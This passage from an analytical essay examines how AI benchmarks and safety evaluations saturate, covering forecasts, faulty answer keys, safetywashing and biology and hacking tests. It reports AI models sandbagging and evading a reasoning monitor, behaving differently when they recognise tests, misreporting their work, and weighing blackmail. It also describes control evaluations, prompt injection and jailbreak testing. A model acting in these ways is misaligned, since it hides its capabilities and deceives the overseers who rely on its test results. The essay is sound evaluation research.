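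A curve of this kind can fit any two points, so the forecast needs checking against other results. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), which covers the questions without images, lists a best score of 18.6 per cent on 1 April 2025. The curve gives about 12 per cent for that date. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, an undated ranking, lists Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5 per cent, which the curve reaches in about June 2026.

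The early result shows how badly such a forecast can go wrong. A curve drawn in April 2025 through 8 and 18.6 per cent would have predicted 95 per cent by the middle of 2026, but the record was still about 20 points short of that in November.

The model also suggests that a test stays informative for longer when its questions vary more in difficulty. The speed k is the rate at which skill rises divided by the spread of difficulty among the questions. Scores take 4.4/k months to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling, or about 28 months for HLE. Doubling the spread of difficulty would double this period. Making every question harder by the same amount would delay the period without lengthening it, and scores would spend longer near zero, where the test also can't distinguish between AI systems.

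### How faulty questions lower the ceiling

A model can't reach 100 per cent if some of the official answers are wrong, unless it gives the same wrong answers. If a share f of the questions is faulty and a strong model still matches the official answer on a share g of those, the ceiling is:

C = 1 − f(1 − g)

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions with help from several AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged and repaired 1,143. The other 689 remained undecided, often because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge. For each repair, two independent teams proposed fixes, and another group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

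Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If all of the improvement came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the test. That is fewer than the number of repairs, probably because many repairs were to the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score.

These figures may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models' answers to help find faults and suggest repairs. That could have moved some official answers closer to models' usual answers. But experts made the final decisions, and even half as many faults would matter when comparing the top-ranked models.

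When a quarter of the questions are faulty, the ceiling is 80 per cent if a strong model matches a fifth of the faulty answers, and 90 per cent if it matches three fifths. The table shows the forecast recalculated for each ceiling from the same two scores.

| Assumed ceiling (per cent) | Score at 95 per cent of the ceiling | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.0 | November 2027 |
| 90 | 85.5 | July 2027 |
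| 80 | 76.0 | January 2027 |

Changing the assumption about faulty questions moves the date by ten months. If the ceiling is 80 per cent rather than 100, a score of 74.2 leaves about 6 points of room for improvement instead of 26.

HLE's makers have since issued a smaller version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, 272 of which include an image. Artificial Analysis gives models one attempt at each question and no tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent in the firm's October 2026 results. That score can't be compared directly with 74.2 on the full HLE, because the questions, the model and the rules all differ.

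Cleaner questions should raise the highest achievable score, but a smaller set makes each score less precise. A score of 68 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way on 1,000 questions, compared with 1.8 on 2,500.

### When a crowded top means mastery

The index measures how close the top scores are, but not why they are close. It uses the best score so far in place of the true ceiling, so a benchmark looks saturated whenever the top models perform equally well, even if their scores are low. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent, a difference of five questions. On LiveBench the top five were about one point apart at roughly 79 per cent. Both tests count as very highly saturated, although the top models still fail about a fifth of LiveBench.

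Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. When models reach the real ceiling of a valid test, they have learned the task and the test has served its purpose. Judging by its scores, MATH-500 looks like such a case, but the researchers also list it as contaminated. In slides for a talk on the study, Akhtar and Reuel say the worst case is saturation on a test with known validity problems, because it creates false confidence that a question about ability is settled.

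Inspecting the remaining failures, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, can help tell these cases apart. Testing on new questions of the same kind would show whether a high score depended on memorization.

A model that has really mastered a test may still be less capable than the test's name suggests. In an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham argues that models with high GPQA scores can answer similar self-contained science questions. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch, says that in 2020 he would have predicted that models scoring even 50 per cent on such questions would change the economy far more than they did. Both views can be right, because most scientific work does not consist of self-contained questions with known answers.

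A saturated test can still rule out weak systems. *EvalSafetyGap* describes such tests as useful coarse filters that are no longer reliable for ranking the leading models. A new model that scores 60 per cent on MATH-500 is clearly behind, even though the test can't show which of the top five models is best.

### The case for longer-lasting tests

Burnham thinks pessimism about benchmarks has gone too far. GPT-4 made many tests useless, and so did reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but each time researchers found harder tasks. GPQA predates reasoning models and stayed informative after they arrived, although scores jumped. It was expensive to make because several experts reviewed every question, and specialists tried questions from each other's fields to confirm that outsiders found them hard.

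Burnham also says that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". If a model gets everything right when a test comes out, people still learn that it can do those tasks, which they may only have suspected before. That is a good reason to run the test once, but the test won't help anyone compare later models.

Cost is a more serious difficulty, because harder tests need scarcer experts and longer tasks, and some now cost millions of dollars. Adamczewski expects people to keep paying because more powerful systems make the results more valuable, and guesses that AI tools roughly double the speed of the work. Epoch AI builds benchmarks itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

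Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, tries to cover a wider range of difficulty. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model gets a program's documentation and a working copy, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves identically. The original can be a ten-line utility or, in principle, an operating system kernel with tens of millions of lines, so the designers can add much harder tasks without changing the rules.

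Even so, models solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. At the time of the podcast, the best systems could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. They had not finished the hardest tasks, which involved programs of around 100,000 lines, but Adamczewski thought they probably could with a larger computing budget. Burnham recommends trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest, to avoid spending months on a test that is saturated on release.

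## Which of these lessons hold for safety evaluations?

Much of the practical advice from leaderboards, such as keeping test questions out of the training data and checking the official answers, also holds for safety evaluations. The most reassuring finding, that rankings often hold up on new data when scores don't, is less useful because a decision to release a model usually depends on the score. Language models can also often recognise a test and may behave differently in it, a problem that ImageNet's contest never had.

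### Order and level

A leaderboard only has to rank models correctly, but most safety decisions depend on a model's absolute performance. Suppose a rule lets a company release a model only if it refuses at least 95 per cent of harmful requests. On the official test, model A refuses 97 per cent and model B 95.5, so both pass. On new prompts of the same kind, both models lose 11 points, roughly what the ImageNet models lost on new photographs. A now refuses 86 per cent and B 84.5. The ranking is still correct, but both models fail the rule.

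Inflation that all models share doesn't change the differences between their scores, but it can let a model pass a fixed threshold that it would fail on fresh prompts. If the inflation is 11 points, a model that refuses only 84 per cent of fresh prompts scores 95 per cent and passes the 95 per cent rule. Regulators can't fix this by adding 11 points to the pass mark, because no model can score 106 per cent.

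Laws already depend on levels of this kind. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical works on benchmarks for the European Commission's research centre. They point out that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure.

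Some safety decisions do need only a ranking. A company choosing between two filters for harmful requests wants the better one, and a company replacing a model may want to know that the new one is no worse. But if the old model was unsafe, the new one could be no worse and still be unsafe.

Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest a procedure, borrowed from educational testing, for exposing such differences. Testers state what they want to conclude from a score and list the conditions under which it follows. They then collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. To conclude that A refuses more than B, they must show that fresh prompts affect both models about equally. To conclude that A refuses at least 95 per cent, they must show that the test prompts are as hard to catch as the ones people will really send, which is much more difficult.

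### What saturation means for each kind of test

Saturation of an ordinary benchmark deprives researchers of a way to compare models, but when models saturate a dangerous-capability evaluation, developers lose an argument for releasing them. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes that argument as it stood when models were first reaching high scores on such tests. Lawrence Chan of the testing organisation METR said that companies were implicitly relying on the idea that a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon.

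The quiz covers knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, so a failing score is evidence that the model can't make a weapon. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Once a model saturates the quiz, its score can no longer rule out danger, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous either. Saturation can happen quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview nearly matched human experts on part of a biology test about two months after the test was released.

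A low score is less trustworthy on a safety evaluation than on a leaderboard. Leaderboard entrants try hard to score well, but a developer that hopes to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous skills. Testers who use poor instructions or leave out useful tools will underestimate the model's abilities, and nobody in the company has a commercial reason to correct them. Eriksson and colleagues also cite evidence that developers can program a model to underperform on tests, a practice called sandbagging.

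Once tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities, Chan says, developers have to argue that the model can't do harm while people are watching it closely. To support that argument, they need to test their safety measures. In a control evaluation, testers assume that the model is trying to defeat these measures and see whether it could succeed. Human testers propose strategies, such as behaving well during testing and badly afterwards, and check whether the model can carry them out. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops these tests, compares them to bank security, which has to work even if a few tellers are dishonest. At the time of the article, Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had also written that full safety cases for much more advanced models were not yet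 possible.

### No failures in 300 trials

On a safeguard evaluation, saturation looks like success, because the best possible result is that the model refuses every harmful request. But a perfect score on a small test leaves room for many failures. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

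p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 300 trials that comes to 1 per cent.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 |

A 1 per cent failure rate would be excellent on ImageNet, but a chatbot with that rate would give 10,000 harmful answers to a million harmful requests. People can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 69 attempts has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

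The calculation also assumes the conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka set for any test score, including independent examples from one fixed source. Safety prompts often violate these conditions. Suppose the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 basic requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate rises to 9.5 per cent. Real attackers also search for wording that works rather than drawing prompts at random, so a bound on the average failure rate doesn't limit what they can find.

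Reusing the prompts also makes the results less informative. If a developer finds five failures, trains the model to refuse those five requests and runs the same test again, a clean result is little evidence of how the model handles other requests. This is adaptive overfitting, although here the developer is right to fix known faults. Measuring what the fix achieved requires new prompts.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

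A safety score may rise simply because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

"Safetywashing" starts with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It rescales each benchmark's scores to the same mean and spread, then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum, the capabilities score, accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation. In the part of the list that the paper prints, it ranges from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The paper then reverses safety scores where necessary, so that higher always means safer, and calculates the Spearman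 correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if they are opposite.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
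| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

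In the study by Ren and colleagues, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and around half of the safety benchmarks seemed largely to measure general ability. Using more computation in training was often enough to raise a model's safety score. For example, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with training computation, among the models for which the researchers could estimate it.

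The choice of metric can produce the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = E[(P − c)²] + E[P(1 − P)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence and P is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that always reports 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a metric based on the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

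AdvGLUE tests a model's robustness by adding typos, paraphrases and other disturbances to GLUE questions. Its correlation with capabilities was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the undisturbed questions, so the disturbances hardly changed what the test measured. Winogender, the gender test in SuperGLUE, had a correlation of 0.76 with capabilities. Its makers had warned that it can't prove the absence of bias, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such warnings have much effect. They say Google DeepMind reported one part of another bias test, BBQ, as a safety result, although BBQ's designers had included that part only for comparison.

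The correlations are less precise than they look in the table. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4, Ren and colleagues' upper limit for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Several of the models also come from the same companies, which makes the uncertainty even larger. This doesn't undermine the correlations above 0.8, but the true correlation for jailbreaks could easily be zero.

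It is harder to say what a high correlation implies. Defenders of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions, argue that a system's abilities are distinct from its aims, and that abilities may carry over to new situations when good aims don't. Ren and colleagues reply that the popular benchmarks fail to separate the two, which is a fair criticism of MT-Bench. They also call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to research, but correlations between test scores can't establish that.

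A test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be valid. Understanding a question may well help a model avoid a common misconception, in which case more capable models really are better in that respect. Ren and colleagues accept this and conclude that if a property improves with scale anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. For WMDP, a strong correlation is to be expected, because it measures dangerous knowledge. A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability at all.

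Later work gives some support to Ren and colleagues' distinction between knowing what is right and tending to do it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI followed the company's o3 model through a stretch of training meant to increase its abilities, before any safety training. In many of their test scenarios, the share of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before, so greater ability did not bring better behaviour there. The study followed only one model, but following it over time avoids comparing products of different companies. Ren and colleagues studied models from around early 2024, such as Llama 3, so their exact figures are out of date, and they advise developers to recalculate them as training methods change.

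### Models that recognise the test

Unlike ImageNet classifiers, which had no way to distinguish contest photographs from others, language models can often recognize when they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety laboratory Apollo Research recalls an early case in which perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a model's runs included a remark that the situation could be a test.

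By 2025 models remarked on being tested often enough to cast doubt on results. OpenAI and Apollo had trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to reason about safety rules before acting. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought...*, covert actions fell from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models frequently wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test, and the researchers showed that recognising this reduced covert actions. Hobbhahn adds that some of the training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Part of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

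Capability training, as well as safety training, can make a model more likely to say it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of runs during capability training, although that training contained no such tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability. They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task, beyond the scenario in the prompt. In real use, it appeared in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal programming conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

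Researchers usually measure awareness by reading a model's reasoning, which works only while the model writes down what influences its answer. One of the OpenAI scenarios tempts the model to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in that scenario fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons.

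Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs the model recognised the test are connected to a concrete choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of test recognition.

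Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. Researchers at first worried mainly that it would make models behave better. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* quotes interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind who found that the effect depends on the purpose the model infers for the scenario. Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case, its reasoning described blackmail as the solution to "a classic puzzle setup".

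Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and says the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

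Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's correct purpose shifted the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. Wrong descriptions of the test's purpose were most common in the outputs of the models with the largest gaps.

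An informal experiment on Anthropic's models seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53. But the line also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, so it may have worked the same way as naming the purpose did for Hsu and Arnesen. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

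Models' ability to recognise tests can distort their rankings as well as their scores. Suppose a model lies in 10 per cent of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1 per cent when it does. If it recognises 40 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10, or 6.4 per cent. A successor that lies at the same rates in each situation but recognises 90 per cent of tests has a measured rate of 1.9 per cent, and looks more than three times as honest. In the earlier example, the inflation b cancelled out because it was the same for both models. But the gaps that Hsu and Arnesen found differ between models by up to 27 points, so two models with equal test scores could be that far apart in real use.

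The problem also makes safety evaluations age in a way that older benchmarks didn't. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and the limits of each. Gonzales reports the company's view that awareness increases with every generation of models. More capable models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A scenario that was realistic enough for one generation may be obviously artificial to the next, even if nobody has leaked it.

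Evaluation awareness can increase quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to near the level of American models in a few months. The finding comes from Neo Research, and *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness made the results too hard to interpret.

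One response is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next reply. Across four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, this gave informative estimates of how often the models would misbehave after release, and the models showed rates of evaluation awareness much closer to those in real use. The method works less well when the model has to use tools, because someone must simulate the tools' replies, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can still let the model tell that it is being tested.

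A model could also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a simulation. Suppose testers tell a model that it is attacking a simulated network, but a configuration error has given the model access to the internet. If it behaves worse when it thinks it is in an exercise, as Gemini did with puzzles, it could do real damage.

### Advice that carries over

The rules for building a sound test apply to safety evaluations without change. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends, among other things, that the makers of language model benchmarks define what they want to measure, choose representative tasks, prepare for contamination, compare models with proper statistics and analyse the errors. But the consequences of ignoring this advice depend on the kind of test.

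Contamination of a safeguard evaluation makes a model look safer than it is, because the model can learn to refuse the published prompts and still answer new ones. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, leaked answers make a model seem more dangerous than it is. That error is safer, though it may delay a useful product.

Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, because they lower the highest score a model can reach. If faulty questions cap scores on a test of hazardous knowledge at 80 per cent, no model will reach an alarm threshold of 85 per cent, however dangerous it is.

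Safety evaluations are also open to the problem Chatbot Arena had with private versions. If a rule requires a model to refuse 95 per cent of a random sample of 300 harmful requests, a model whose true refusal rate is 94 per cent will pass by luck a little over a quarter of the time. If the developer may draw five separate samples and report only the best result, the model will pass about 80 per cent of the time. As on a leaderboard, the remedy is to count every attempt.

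Reading individual answers matters at least as much in safety evaluations as it did for ImageNet's labels. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 when peralice ran it on tasks that tempt models to cheat. The automatic grader still marked some of its runs as cheating, and a close check of the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used. On a quick reading, the flagged runs had looked like the grader's errors because the model's account of its work seemed honest.

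## How long have safety evaluations lasted so far?

Tests of dangerous abilities have typically lasted from a few months to a year and a half before a new model passed the mark developers had set. TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, lasted about three years, and one set of biology questions still works after more than two years because OpenAI rewrote it in a harder form. When a test stopped being useful, developers built a harder one, brought in experts, ran trials to measure how much the model helped people, or assumed the model had the dangerous ability and added protections.

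### When a test stops informing

Most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out and rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test indicates that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score is inconclusive. Rule-in tests set a higher bar, and passing one is evidence that the model has the ability. Some tests serve both purposes, including a set of long virology tasks on which a score below 50 per cent is evidence against the ability and one above 80 per cent is evidence for it. Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent on the influenza task and 90 per cent on the coronavirus task.

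A test can therefore become useless for a release decision while models could still score much higher on it. The non-profit SecureBio makes a virology test, VCT, in which a model must pick every true statement about a laboratory problem and no false ones. Human virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, which Anthropic uses as its threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 55.8 for GPT-6 Astra. VCT still separates these models, but all three scores are above the threshold, so none can rule out dangerous capability. The choice of threshold also affects how long a test lasts. OpenAI sets its own at 31 per cent, roughly the level of the best fifth of the virologists, so a model scoring between the two thresholds would fail Anthropic's rule-out and pass OpenAI's.

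### Truthfulness and refusals

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions that can lead people to repeat popular misconceptions. Early in 2022, OpenAI cited it as evidence that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was more truthful than GPT-3. The TruthfulQA paper had found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned more of the false beliefs in their training text. By 2024 the pattern had reversed. Ren and colleagues found that scores largely followed general ability, so the test had lost its purpose whether or not any model had reached the maximum score.

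Models have come close to the maximum score on refusal tests. OpenAI used to report how often its models responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests, until the scores became "relatively saturated". It replaced the set with Production Benchmarks, built from conversations that its existing models handled badly. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the company warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. A new model can also score better by making different mistakes from the older models, a weakness Bowman and Dahl saw in language tests built the same way.

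OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to divert an AI agent from its task, became saturated faster. OpenAI dropped two such tests as saturated and introduced another with GPT-5.6, using attacks written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of these attacks, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent. On a companion test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, Astra reached 99.99 per cent, and OpenAI calls that test saturated too. Both tests lasted about one model generation. However, OpenAI also uses this type of attacker in training, so part of the gain may come from familiarity. For its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, it takes half the prompts from an attacker that it kept out of training.

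### Biology tests

LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, came out in July 2024. In one part, the model must find the error in the instructions for an experiment. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on the multiple-choice version of this part, compared with about 79 for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer. OpenAI then rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model has to write its own answer, and tested 19 scientists with doctorates to set a threshold of 54 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent, or 45.4 if every refusal counts as correct. The multiple-choice version was nearly saturated within two months, but the rewritten questions could still rule out that a model had reached the threshold 26 months after LAB-Bench was published.

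In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This was the first public failure to rule out dangerous biological capabilities in a model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers about ten tests, including LAB-Bench, virology questions and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. The company released the model with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a "precautionary and provisional action", a phrase quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

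Anthropic then had to judge whether its models could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, the threshold for the next level, ASL-4. Its automated tests for this lasted until Opus 4.6, nine months later. In that model's card, Anthropic wrote that the tests "no longer provide meaningful signal for rule-out". Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks in a computational biology set. It also scored 60 per cent on questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14 per cent on a subset. Anthropic couldn't say what score on those questions would indicate danger, and it worried that a model could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of small improvements.

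OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had passed the threshold on three, and the company was considering retiring two of those as saturated. OpenAI had three other tests for a more serious level of capability, which includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. It retired two of them because of faults in their design, although Astra scored only 0 and 11 per cent on them. The first asked which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The number of correct answers was supposed to be secret, but an identifier in the test software contained "single_true", and some early versions of the model inferred from it that there was only one. The second used another program's predictions to score DNA designs, so a model could raise its score by copying that program's mistakes.

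Four tests, three of them new, now cover the more serious threshold, and Astra fell short on all four. They use mostly unpublished laboratory results, so the answers can't be in the training data. On a test of how well variants of a virus shell package DNA, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor 0.529, against a threshold of 0.600. On a test of how mutations affect a human protein, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, still below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says setting these thresholds was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests may last longer than their predecessors, but it is less clear what passing them would mean.

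Low scores on biology tests have also become harder to interpret. Astra scored 63 per cent on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, apparently below the threshold of 80, but its score rose to 90 when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. A model can also underperform deliberately. Astra's score on WMDP, a quiz on hazardous knowledge, dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent when OpenAI told it to do badly. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment shows that a low score needs more supporting evidence than it used to, though not that Astra hides its abilities without being told to.

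The newest models continue the pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again places the company's leading model at the High level for biology and the Critical level for hacking, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore now tests whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it also says that its test of running online influence campaigns "appears saturated".

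### Hacking tests

Cybench, published in August 2024, consists of 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions. Each requires a model to find and exploit a deliberate weakness to obtain hidden text. Anthropic ran 37 of them. On a single attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60 per cent on average, Opus 4.5 solved 79 per cent and Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent. With 30 attempts at each puzzle, Opus 4.6 solved them all. Anthropic declared the test saturated in February 2026, 18 months after it appeared. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the Opus 4.6 system card, reports that the company said it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. That was somewhat overstated, because Opus 4.6 solved only 66 per cent of another test, CyberGym, on the first attempt.

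In July 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an Axios interview with David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin. Slater said that the firm's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team regarded those tests as "totally saturated". The four weeks are counted from when the team started, not from when the tests were released. Armadin sells attack testing, so it benefits if public tests seem inadequate. Its account is also slightly at odds with Opus 4.5's score of 79 per cent on Cybench in November 2025, though a team that can make many attempts will solve more tasks than a single attempt does.

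In September 2026 OpenAI retired CVE-Bench and its internal set of hacking puzzles as saturated and adopted several harder tests. One of these, ExploitBench, has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, then has to build an attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting tried, so the test was already saturated for OpenAI's purposes when OpenAI adopted it.

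Memory may have helped Astra. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but took control of the program using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore made a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported, so memory can't account for most of its skill. Models still have room to improve on at least one of the newly adopted tests, ExploitGym, where OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

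The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into over many steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had done so in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

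Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, the calculation used earlier for refusals gives a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If AISI started work on Zero Energy in April, the test therefore lasted at most five months before the public could use a model capable of solving it.

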